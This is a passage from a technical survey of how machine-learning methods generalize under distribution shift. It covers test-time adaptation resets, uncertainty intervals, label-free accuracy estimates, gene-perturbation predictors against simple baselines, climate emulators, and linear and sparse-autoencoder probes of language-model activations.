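The shorter test would have missed the collapse of CoTTA and ETA. Of the seven earlier methods that learn from their own predictions, only EATA stayed above the original model throughout these tests. But EATA also failed with a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% at the medium level against 42.0% without adaptation, and a stronger penalty didn't help. Recomputing the batch means and variances, with no learning, beat the original ResNet-50 in every test.

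RDumb is ETA with the original weights restored every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declines more slowly than it rose. The exact interval also makes little difference. On the four corruptions that Press and colleagues used to choose it, accuracy varied by only 0.7 points for intervals between 500 and 2,000 batches. RDumb's protection against collapse is therefore simple, but its adaptation step is as elaborate as ETA's.

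Resets limit the damage, but they don't guarantee a gain. Press and colleagues tested nine networks at the hard level. RDumb beat the unadapted model on seven, tied on one, and lost on a Swin transformer, scoring 8.0% against the unadapted model's 9.3%. EATA beat RDumb on four of the nine.

### Choosing when and where to reset

A fixed schedule can reset a model that is working well or leave a failing one alone for too long. Timing resets better requires a warning sign that doesn't depend on labels. Press and colleagues found that the model's weights grow very large during collapse, but only after accuracy has fallen.

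Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, watch the predictions instead. They average the raw class scores over a batch, convert the averages to probabilities $\hat p_c$, and compute

$$C_t=\sum_c \hat p_c\log\hat p_c$$

This is entropy with the sign reversed, so it rises when predictions concentrate on few classes. The method resets when $C_t$ exceeds its own running average $\bar C_{t-1}$, and the size of the excess determines the share of layers to restore:

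$$r_t=r_0+\lambda_r\,(C_t-\bar C_{t-1})$$

The method restores layers starting from the output, where errors from wrong labels tend to appear first. With 15 layers and $r_t=0.5$, it restores the last eight. A penalty also pulls parameters that were important earlier back towards their saved values.

The table compares this adaptive reset with RDumb's fixed schedule on the long benchmark. ROID is a newer adaptation method that continually blends the current weights with the original ones.

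| Adaptation method | Reset | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | None | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA | Fixed | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA | Adaptive | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | None | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID | Fixed | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID | Adaptive | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

The adaptive reset beats the fixed one by two or three points at the easy and medium levels and by about seven at the hard level. Lim and colleagues chose its settings using part of the hard level, while RDumb's fixed interval was chosen using other corruptions, so the lead at the hard level may be somewhat inflated. With a vision transformer, that lead was only 1.2 points for ETA and 2.4 for ROID. ReservoirTTA, another recent add-on, beat the adaptive reset in a few easy and medium comparisons but did much worse at the hard level.

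These results are fragile. EATA, for example, scored 8.7% at the hard level in the original tests, but when Lim and colleagues ran it with the same type of network, it scored 0.8%, below the unadapted model's 1.3%.

The fixed schedule did worst when the corruptions lasted for irregular periods. In one such test at the hard level, ROID scored 16.5% without resets, 16.0% with fixed resets and 21.6% with adaptive ones. Partial resets also preserve knowledge that is useful when old conditions return. Over 20 rounds of the same four corruptions, accuracy stayed at about 36% with fixed resets but rose from 36% to 43% with adaptive ones.

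It is less clear how much the precise timing contributes. Replacing the adaptive timing with a reset every 20,000 batches cut accuracy at the hard level from 21.4% to 17.2%, but that interval is 20 times RDumb's. In another experiment, a more sensitive alarm improved accuracy even though it caused more resets of models that were adapting correctly. Unnecessary resets seem to do little harm, which is also why RDumb works.

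### Adapting physics models before use

A neural surrogate is a network that imitates a slow physics simulation. Engineers often know which designs they want to examine next, even though they haven't simulated them, and training can make use of those unlabelled inputs. Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026), in *SIMSHIFT*, tested this approach, which is called unsupervised domain adaptation. It differs from test-time adaptation because the model stops changing before anyone uses it. The training loss is

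$$L=L_{\text{simulation}}+\lambda\,d\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

where $x$ are the old designs, $x'$ the new ones, and $d$ measures how much their features differ. CORAL and DANN supply two of the four distances. In DomainBed they could compare only the training domains with one another, but here they can see inputs from the new domain.

The benchmark covers hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks. Each has easy, medium and hard shifts, which move the most influential design parameter progressively further from its training range. The main results are for the medium level. For each task, the table shows the network with the lowest average error in the new range, along with the error in a quantity engineers care about, such as stress along a centre line.

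| Task | Average error, unadapted | Average error, adapted | Engineering error, unadapted | Engineering error, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.117 | 0.101 |
| Metal forming | 0.072 | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.132 |
| Electric motor | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Heatsink | 0.490 | 0.365 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

Adaptation lowered the average error in all 13 combinations of task and network. Setinek and colleagues plot all three levels of shift only for hot rolling, where adaptation helped at each level, though the error still grew with the shift. But the unadapted network predicted the stress in formed metal better, with about a quarter of the adapted network's error.

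These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best pairing of adaptation algorithm and model-selection rule for each network. A developer couldn't identify that pairing without simulating the new designs, and no algorithm or rule was consistently best. Two of the rules reweight old designs to resemble new ones, which has no theoretical basis when the two ranges don't overlap. In six of the 13 cases, the rule in the best pairing was to pick the model with the lowest error on old designs. For the electric motor, adaptation reduced the error by about 25% on old designs as well as new ones, so the extra penalty may have acted as general regularization there.

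### Do error bars widen when they should?

A model that does badly on new data is less dangerous if its predictions come with a measure of uncertainty. For a numerical prediction, this can be an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The share of true values that actually fall inside is called coverage. Split conformal prediction is a simple way to build such intervals. A developer measures the model's errors on held-out examples, finds the size $q$ that about 95% of them stay below, and reports $f(x)\pm q$, where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction. This guarantees at least 95% coverage on average if the new examples are interchangeable with the held-out ones.

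*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Its soft shift changes the mix of cases but mostly stays within the training range. In five datasets, the hard shift goes beyond that range, for example to concrete older than 28 days or a power plant in hotter weather. In the other two, the hard shift changes the relation between readings and outcome, because engines develop a new kind of fault or an air-quality sensor enters its first winter. The table shows average coverage for six methods and the width of their intervals as a share of the outcome's full range.

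| Method | Coverage, ID | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost (boosted trees that predict a mean and a spread) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Split conformal, around boosted trees | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
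| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 under hard shift for all 11 methods that always give an interval. Coverage alone favours wide intervals, so Lawal and colleagues also used a score that adds 40 times the size of each miss to the interval's width. They detected no consistent ranking of the methods by that score at any level of shift, although seven datasets are too few to rule one out.

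The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Coverage averaged 0.46 on the five datasets that went beyond the training range and 0.81 on the two where the relation between inputs and outputs changed. Gaussian processes, which widen their intervals away from the training data, had the best overall coverage but the worst on the winter air-quality data, where the readings resembled the training data. Their monthly coverage there was 0.69 to 0.74 from December to March, even though their results on held-out data from the earlier months had been good.

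The methods failed for different reasons. Tree-based models predict a constant beyond their last split. The forest, trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing, predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing. This was the value it had learned at 25%, and the true average at 40% was 25.4. Its intervals covered only 2% of cases. The deep ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, but not wide enough. On ship data, a Gaussian process with default settings gave intervals that covered every case but were useless because they were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes.

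The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new ones. When too few do, it returns an infinite interval, which rules nothing out. It did this on 85% of cases under hard shift, and on 98% where the data fell outside the training range. That is sensible when information is missing, but its finite intervals could still be wrong. On the concrete data, it gave finite intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

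Tuning didn't fix the elaborate methods' poor results under hard shift. Lawal and colleagues found that improvements on validation data from the training range correlated with improvements under soft shift (0.40) but barely with improvements under hard shift (0.04).

### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital may want to know how accurate a classifier will be on its own scans before anyone labels them. One simple estimate is average confidence, the mean probability that the model gives to its chosen class. Since networks are often overconfident, this is usually too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed looking at how confidence changes instead. With accuracy $A$ and average confidence $K$ on the familiar data $P$ and the new data $Q$, the simplest form of their estimate is

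$$\hat A_Q=A_P-(K_P-K_Q)$$

If a model is 76% accurate and 80% confident on familiar images, and its confidence falls to 65% on sketches, average confidence predicts 65% accuracy and the difference of confidences predicts 61%. The second estimate is exact if the model is overconfident by the same amount on both sets.

Guillory and colleagues tested ways to predict a model's accuracy under distribution shift. On natural shifts, assuming that accuracy stays the same gave an average error of 23 points. The difference of confidences consistently predicted accuracy better than average confidence did. A linear regression from the change in confidence to the change in accuracy, fitted on synthetic corruptions, cut the prediction error on natural shifts by about 46%. Regressions on more complicated measures of the distance between datasets worked on synthetic corruptions but did worse than average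 confidence on natural shifts.

*ODP-Bench*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It scored how well each method ranked the models, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one. Thresholded confidence learns a confidence cut-off from familiar data and predicts that accuracy on new data will equal the share of examples above it. Agreement uses how often different models give the same answer. COTT compares the predicted labels on new data with the true labels on familiar data. The last row averages the paper's figures over all 29 datasets.

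| New data | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (synthetic corruptions) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CheXpert (worst group) | −0.75 | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |
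| Average of 29 datasets | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Thresholded confidence, one of the simplest methods, has the highest average of the ten methods. Most methods did well on synthetic corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on, but failed on many natural shifts. They did worst on groups for which a spurious cue is misleading. For example, a network that has learned to link blond hair with women will confidently misclassify blond men, so its confidence gives no sign of the error.

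The poor average for the difference of confidences doesn't quite contradict Guillory and colleagues, who measured the error of each estimate rather than how well the estimates ranked models. Yu and colleagues also describe the score as the change in confidence alone, but the formula requires adding each model's accuracy on familiar data. If they left it out, they were ranking models' OOD accuracy by a prediction of how much accuracy would drop.

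### Small test sets chosen from past results

Developers can also save effort by estimating a model's performance from only part of a test set. Several methods use other models' past results to pick the most informative questions or to predict the full score. The shift here is between the models that supplied those results and the ones a developer now wants to test.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared such methods with random choice on benchmarks for language, multimodal and agent models. A random subset usually works well, but sometimes it happens to be too easy or too hard. For $M$ models tested on $k$ of $N$ questions, they write the typical size of the resulting shared error as

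$$s=\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\;\sigma\,\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of one model's scores across questions and $\rho$ is how strongly the models' successes and failures coincide. With 100 of 1,000 questions, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\rho=0.5$, the shared error is about 3.7 percentage points for five models, and testing more models can't bring it below about 3.4.

Their method, BestRand, reduces this error while still sampling at random. It draws a random pool four times larger than the subset it needs and runs five existing models on the pool. It then draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one where those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The table shows the average error in the estimated score, in percentage points.

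| Method | New models from other families | Newer models | Average over all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Random choice | 1.97 | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| ZipBench | 2.16 | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 2.20 | 2.27 | 2.36 |
| Anchor Points | 7.26 | 8.23 | 7.11 |

The average also covers tests in which the past models were stronger or weaker than the new ones. In all five shifted settings, every method that learned from past results did worse than random choice. On the text benchmarks without a deliberate shift, ZipBench had a slightly lower average error than random choice (3.23 points against 3.47), and BestRand's was lower still at 2.92. Ling and colleagues used only five past models in their main experiments, which puts methods that learn from past results at a disadvantage. With results from hundreds or thousands of models, the best of those methods roughly matched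 BestRand.

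## Do large models predict unseen experiments better than averages and linear formulas?

Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data, and their developers hope they will generalize to cases missing from a task's own training data. Biologists have tested this by predicting the results of experiments that switch genes off or on, including genes not altered in the training data. In several comparisons, averages and linear formulas predicted the results at least as well as the large models. The ranking depends partly on the scoring method, and some learned models do better under other methods. Even then, most of their accuracy comes from genes whose effects resemble those of genes in the training data.

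### The task and four simple predictions

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, and sequencing can count those copies for thousands of genes in a single cell. Biologists can also perturb a chosen gene, turning it down or up with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. Averaging over the cells that received the same perturbation gives a profile with one number per gene, usually on a logarithmic scale. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* (Yu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 200 million possible perturbations of one or two human genes, too many for laboratories to test.

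Let $y^{\varnothing}$ be the profile of untreated control cells and $y^A$ the profile after altering gene $A$. Most studies use some of these four baselines:

- No change: $\hat y = y^{\varnothing}$.
- Mean: $\hat y = b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y^{i}$, the average profile over the $N$ perturbations in the training data.
- Additive: $\hat y^{AB} = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$, for a pair of genes whose separate effects are known.
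- Linear: $\hat y^{p} = G\,W\,v_p + b$, where $G$ contains a short vector for every measured gene, $v_p$ is a short vector for the perturbation, and training fits only the matrix $W$.

The no-change and mean baselines make the same prediction whichever gene is altered. The linear model needs vectors to represent the genes, and the simplest source is the training data. Principal component analysis, which summarizes the data by their main patterns of variation, gives each measured gene ten numbers. The altered gene is usually one of the measured genes, so its ten numbers can also serve as $v_p$. The matrix $W$ then has only 100 entries.

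An invented example with three genes shows how the additive formula works.

| Profile | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| $A$ switched on | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| $B$ switched on | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Additive prediction for both | 6.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Measured result for both | 6.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

For gene 1, the formula gives $6.0+5.5-5.0=6.5$, which is correct. For gene 3, $A$ and $B$ each cause a fall of 0.5, so the formula predicts a fall of 1.0, but the measured fall is only 0.5. Biologists call a departure from the sum a genetic interaction. The interaction is buffering if the joint effect is smaller than the sum, as it is here, and synergistic if it is larger.

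A common measure of error is the $L_2$ distance, the square root of the summed squared errors. Here it is 0.5 for the additive formula, 0.9 for the mean of the two single profiles and 1.9 for no change. Another common measure, Pearson delta, is the correlation across genes between the predicted and measured changes from control. It depends on the pattern of changes but not their overall size, so a prediction with every change half as large as it should be would still get a perfect score.

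### Seven networks against the formulas

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. It also tested GEARS, a network that uses a database of gene functions, and CPA, an earlier network that represents a cell and a perturbation separately and then combines them. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict perturbation effects, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added a linear layer to turn their outputs into gene activity.

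The test on pairs used data in which biologists had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half, with five random splits. Every network had a substantially larger $L_2$ error on the 1,000 most active genes than the additive formula, which used no data on pairs. The overall result was the same with Pearson delta and with the error on only the genes that changed most.

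The additive formula is hard to beat partly because most effects add up. Of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, only 5,035, or about 4%, departed detectably from the sum. A network can therefore improve on the formula in few cases, and its errors in the rest lower its overall accuracy.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the networks could find the interactions. They ranked each network's predictions by how far they departed from the sum of the two single effects, then checked how many of the top ones were real interactions. No network did better than the no-change baseline. That baseline departs furthest from the sum when the two effects add up to a large change, which is also when a buffering interaction can be largest. Buffering was about four times as common as synergy in the data. The networks also predicted mostly buffering, and their rare predictions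 of synergy were seldom correct.

The comparison used three other datasets to test predictions for single genes absent from training. No network consistently beat the mean or the linear model. Linear models using gene vectors from scGPT's and scFoundation's pretraining beat the mean, but did not consistently beat the linear model using vectors from the training data. The most accurate method on all three datasets was a linear model with perturbation vectors from separate experiments, which used a different cell type for two of the datasets and the same type for the third. This model had an advantage because those experiments had already altered the genes being tested. Still, data from actual perturbations helped much more than pretraining on millions of unperturbed cells.

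Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. But they mostly used default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days. They also suggest why earlier papers reported better results for the networks. For example, the linear model in scGPT's own benchmark seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene.

### A response that most perturbations share

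Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, looked at why one average profile can predict the effects of altering hundreds of different genes. Their plots showed that cells with different altered genes looked much alike, except in the activity of the altered gene itself. On three datasets, the average profile's Pearson delta was higher than GEARS's by an average of 0.07 and higher than scGPT's by 0.10. On the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT scored 0.04 higher than the average profile, but the difference was not statistically significant.

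That exception is easy to predict because the experiment is designed to change that gene. Wong and colleagues therefore made a "CRISPR-informed" mean, which changes only the target gene's value in the average profile. It sets that value to zero if the experiment switches the gene off, and to twice the gene's average if the experiment switches it on. They report that this baseline outperforms both networks.

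They also found that a popular version of one dataset, distributed with GEARS, labelled some perturbed cells as controls. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used that version as one of their four datasets. Such errors distort any score based on change from control.

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, studied the shared response on ten datasets. We can write the change caused by perturbation $p$ as

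$$y^p - y^{\varnothing} = s + u_p$$

where $s$ is the average change over all perturbations and $u_p$ is what is particular to $p$. The mean baseline predicts $s$ and nothing else. If $s$ is large, that is enough for a high Pearson delta. On unseen single genes, the mean had a higher Pearson delta than CPA, GEARS and scGPT on all ten datasets.

The shared part can arise because researchers chose genes that all belong to one process, or because many perturbations cause the same stress. In one cell line, 46% of perturbed cells were in the phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of control cells. Viñas Torné and colleagues attribute this to chromosome damage, which stops these cells from dividing. When they matched the two groups more closely by phase, the prediction scores fell significantly. Across the ten datasets, the correlation between the size of the shared response and Pearson delta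 was 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS, so a high score mostly indicated a dataset with a large shared response.

To remove $s$, Viñas Torné and colleagues measured changes from the average perturbed profile instead of from the controls. All the methods then scored low on unseen single genes, with scGPT marginally ahead. They also checked how often a predicted profile was closer to the true profile of its own perturbation than to those of other perturbations. On average, the networks barely beat the mean baseline by this measure. But scGPT did learn something about individual genes, because it could partly predict which unseen perturbations would make chromosomes unstable, with an AUROC of 0.73. No other method was much better than chance at this task.

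### Are the measures at fault?

If the mean wins because a score rewards predicting the shared response, a different score might rank the methods differently. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual measures have two faults. One is that they are sensitive to the control cells. In 10,000 simulated datasets, the mean's Pearson delta rose as the systematic difference between control and perturbed cells grew (correlation 0.54), and also as the number of control cells fell. Pearson delta subtracts the same control average from both the prediction and the truth, so noise in that average makes the two look more alike.

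The other fault is that ordinary squared error weights every gene equally, although most genes hardly respond. Suppose a perturbation moves 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit from their usual levels in perturbed cells. The mean baseline is exactly right for 990 genes and wrong by 1 for the other ten, so its mean squared error is 0.01. A model that identifies those ten genes but is wrong by 0.15 on every gene has a higher error of 0.0225.

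Mejia and colleagues instead use a weighted error,

$$\text{WMSE}=\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

where the weights add up to one and are largest for the genes that most distinguish this perturbation from the others. If all the weight in the example went to the ten genes, the mean's error would be 1 and the model's would still be 0.0225. They also estimate the best score anyone could expect, by splitting the cells that received a perturbation in half and using one half to predict the other. Training GEARS to minimize the weighted error made its predictions less like the mean and improved its performance.

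A measure that gives the mean baseline a score of zero by design can't show whether a network beats a linear or additive formula. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint by Miller and colleagues, compares networks with both formulas on 14 datasets, using 13 measures. They call a measure well calibrated if it clearly separates a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative. Squared error and Pearson delta often failed this test, while weighted and rank-based measures passed it consistently. On the measures that passed, the networks beat the no-change, mean and linear baselines, but they beat the additive formula only in some cases.

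The workshop slides *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025) list the drawbacks of both proposals. Measuring changes from the average perturbed profile removes the shared response, but then it is unclear what a good baseline would be. Scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out the genes that should stay the same, so a model is not penalized for predicting false changes in them. Mejia and colleagues make a similar objection to such filtering, which is partly why they weight the genes instead of dropping any.

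The reply therefore weakens the case for the mean more than the case for the additive formula. The mean does well largely because of the shared response and the many unchanged genes. The additive formula uses the measured effects of the two genes, and it also performed best when Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored only the genes that changed most.

### Results from 2026

The largest comparison so far supports parts of both arguments. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures. For unseen single genes, the correlation between predicted and measured activity exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, mainly because most perturbations change a cell very little. For pairs with at least one gene seen in training, additive and linear baselines often beat the more complex models.

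The result was different when Li and colleagues asked which genes had changed significantly. PerturbNet, the model introduced by Yu, Qian and colleagues, was clearly the best for both single genes and pairs. On unseen single genes, it recovered an average of 56% of the top changed genes, while most other methods failed on several datasets. A statistical test for changed genes depends on how much cells vary as well as on their average, and PerturbNet predicts a whole population of cells. The fine-tuned foundation models predicted too little variation. An average profile contains no information about variation, so it is at a disadvantage on this task, but biologists do care about the task.

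Papers that introduce new models also report mixed results. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports that its model beat all the baselines on nearly all 12 measures on two very large datasets, one of drug treatments and one of immune cells, but came second on a smaller set of gene perturbations. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), the new network was the best deep-learning model, with a Pearson delta of 0.460, but a linear model scored 0.515. The linear model used gene vectors from a language model, so only its last step was simple.

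Results also depend on the choice of test cases. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a majority vote that uses a gene's usual response in training to predict whether it will respond. The vote was 62% to 80% accurate on curated benchmarks but performed much worse on the full, unfiltered data. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* measures how much of the achievable improvement a simple baseline already captures for each perturbation. Across nine datasets, baselines came close to solving about 40% of the cases. The share captured varied across the full range even within a single type of test, so an average over all cases can hide the ones where a better model would help.

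### Accuracy depends on similar training examples

In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined which cases the networks get right. They paired each of three pretrained encoders, which turn a cell's data into a vector, with the same prediction network, called a decoder. They also fitted a linear regression to each decoder's inputs. They tested four cell lines, training the decoder for each line on some of that line's perturbations and all the data from the other three.

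The table shows the average Pearson delta for all held-out perturbations and for those whose measured effect was unlike that of any training perturbation in the same cell line.

| Encoder | Decoder, all | Linear, all | Decoder, unlike training | Linear, unlike training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-600M | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |

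The mean training response scored 0.257 overall and 0.073 on the unlike cases. All three decoders beat the mean overall, but only the one with Tahoe-x1 beat its linear counterpart. On the unlike cases, all the methods did badly, and all three decoders did worse than the linear regression. The linear regression depends on the networks because it uses vectors that the decoder learned during training.

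In liver cells, all three decoders accurately predicted the effect of *RPL6*, a gene that helps build ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. The training data included other ribosomal genes with similar effects. All three poorly predicted the effect of *SNAPC5*, which was far from any effect in training. Across encoders and cell lines, accuracy fell steadily as the distance from effects in training grew, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.92. Weak perturbations may explain some of the decline, since a measured effect that is mostly noise will resemble nothing in training and can't be predicted.

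Zhang and colleagues trace the pattern to the decoder's first attention layer, which adds nearly the same vector to every control cell. The vector's direction identifies the perturbation. Restricting the layer's output to between 4 and 32 directions taken from the training data did not reduce accuracy. The decoder therefore cannot produce a response that needs some other direction.

Before running an experiment, biologists can't know the true effect of a new perturbation, but they can measure how far the predicted effect is from the nearest training effect. This distance correlated with accuracy almost as strongly as the same distance measured from the true effect (0.81 against 0.88, ignoring sign). A cut-off chosen on some cell lines and encoders also worked on others, so biologists can use it to decide which predictions to act on.

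Much of the problem is finding the right training examples to copy. *The Delta Gap* (2026) tested a method that takes GEARS's prediction for a new gene, finds the training perturbations with the most similar effects and averages those effects. The method's Pearson delta was 0.211, compared with 0.076 for GEARS itself. When the search used the new gene's true effect instead of the predicted one, the score rose to 0.592. Nobody could use that version in practice because it requires knowing the answer in advance, but it shows that the training data contained much closer matches than the method found. A linear baseline again beat all the deep models in the same study.

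### Climate projections and natural variability

Noise in the data can also favour a simple method, and climate researchers have tested this by reducing the noise. A full climate model can take weeks of supercomputer time to simulate one path of future emissions. Researchers therefore train emulators, which are fast approximations, on a few simulated paths and use them to predict the results for others. In ClimateBench, a popular benchmark, emulators must predict the climate of 2080 to 2100 under a path that was not in the training data.

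Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, compared deep networks with linear pattern scaling, a method that climate scientists have used for decades. It fits two kinds of straight line:

$$\bar T_t = w\,x_t + b \qquad\qquad y_{k,t} = w_k\,\bar T_t + b_k$$

Here $x_t$ is the total carbon dioxide emitted up to year $t$, $\bar T_t$ is the change in global temperature, and $y_{k,t}$ is the change in temperature or rainfall at place $k$. For example, if a place warms by 1.5 degrees per degree of global warming, the method predicts 3 degrees of local warming when the world warms by 2.

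Linear pattern scaling beat ClimaX, a foundation model with 100 million parameters, on three of the four variables, including temperature and rainfall. Earlier studies had ranked deep networks best on this benchmark. They had discounted an earlier test of pattern scaling because it used the true global temperatures of the test path, which the networks weren't given. Lütjens and colleagues removed that advantage by predicting global temperature from emissions.

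Researchers expected a linear method to do well on temperature, but rainfall responds to warming less regularly. Natural variability probably helps the linear method on rainfall. Even with identical emissions, climate varies from one simulation to the next, sometimes for decades at a time. ClimateBench averages three simulations per emissions path. If the simulations vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ of them still varies by $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is $0.58\sigma$ for three simulations and $0.14\sigma$ for fifty. A flexible network can fit these slow natural swings as if emissions caused them, which a straight line can't do.

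To reduce the noise, Lütjens and colleagues built a new dataset from a different climate model, with 50 simulations per path. On this dataset, a deep network could predict local rainfall more accurately than linear pattern scaling, which was still better for temperature. The network was smaller than ClimaX, so this doesn't show how ClimaX would have done with less noise.

The shift in ClimateBench is also fairly mild, because the test path has emissions between those of the training paths. Linear pattern scaling is known to fail in harder cases, such as predicting the local effects of aerosols or paths where the world overshoots a temperature target and then cools.

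## Do elaborate readers of a language model's activations generalize better than linear ones?

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Developers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to use those numbers to detect things like a harmful request or a false answer, and the simplest probes are linear. So far, sparse autoencoders, which break activations into recognizable concepts, mostly haven't made probes work better on new kinds of text, though researchers hoped they would. Other elaborate designs helped a lot when inputs were much longer than in training, and comparing activations with reference examples helped with some changes from the training data but not others.

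### How a linear probe works

A company that runs a chatbot may want to check every request for signs of misuse. A second language model could do this, but if it is as capable as the first, the cost might double. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations that the first model already computes.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests in a fairly standard way:

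1. Run 450 labelled prompts through the language model.
2. At one layer, record each prompt's activations and average them over the last eight tokens (words or parts of words). This gives a vector $x$ of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model.
3. Standardize each number by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$.

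The probe's estimate that a new prompt is harmful is then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=w\cdot x+b$$

The language model stays the same, unlike in fine-tuning. The score depends only on how far $x$ lies along $w$, so a shift that moves activations at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score.

### Sparse autoencoders under changes of wording

A single activation number usually has no clear meaning, because a network seems to represent more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a much longer list $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from that list:

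$$f=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Training minimizes $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda S(f)$, where $S$ penalizes lists with many active entries. The entries of $f$, called latents, often correspond to recognizable concepts. A detector built on a concept's latent might therefore still work when the wording changes but the concept stays the same.

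In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this hope on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Their autoencoder probe selects the latents whose average values differ most between the two classes and fits a logistic regression to them.

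Eight of the tasks had shifted test sets of 300 examples each. Three sets changed the language of the text, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two contained harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. When both probes were trained on the ordinary data, plain logistic regression on the raw activations generalized better than the autoencoder probe, which often did worse on the shifted sets.

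One task, detecting the phrase "living room", shows what went wrong. A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it was not active on the phrase at all. The latent mostly represented the English words rather than the concept of a living room. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing latents that another language model judged irrelevant to the task. This raised AUROC on two shifted sets by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

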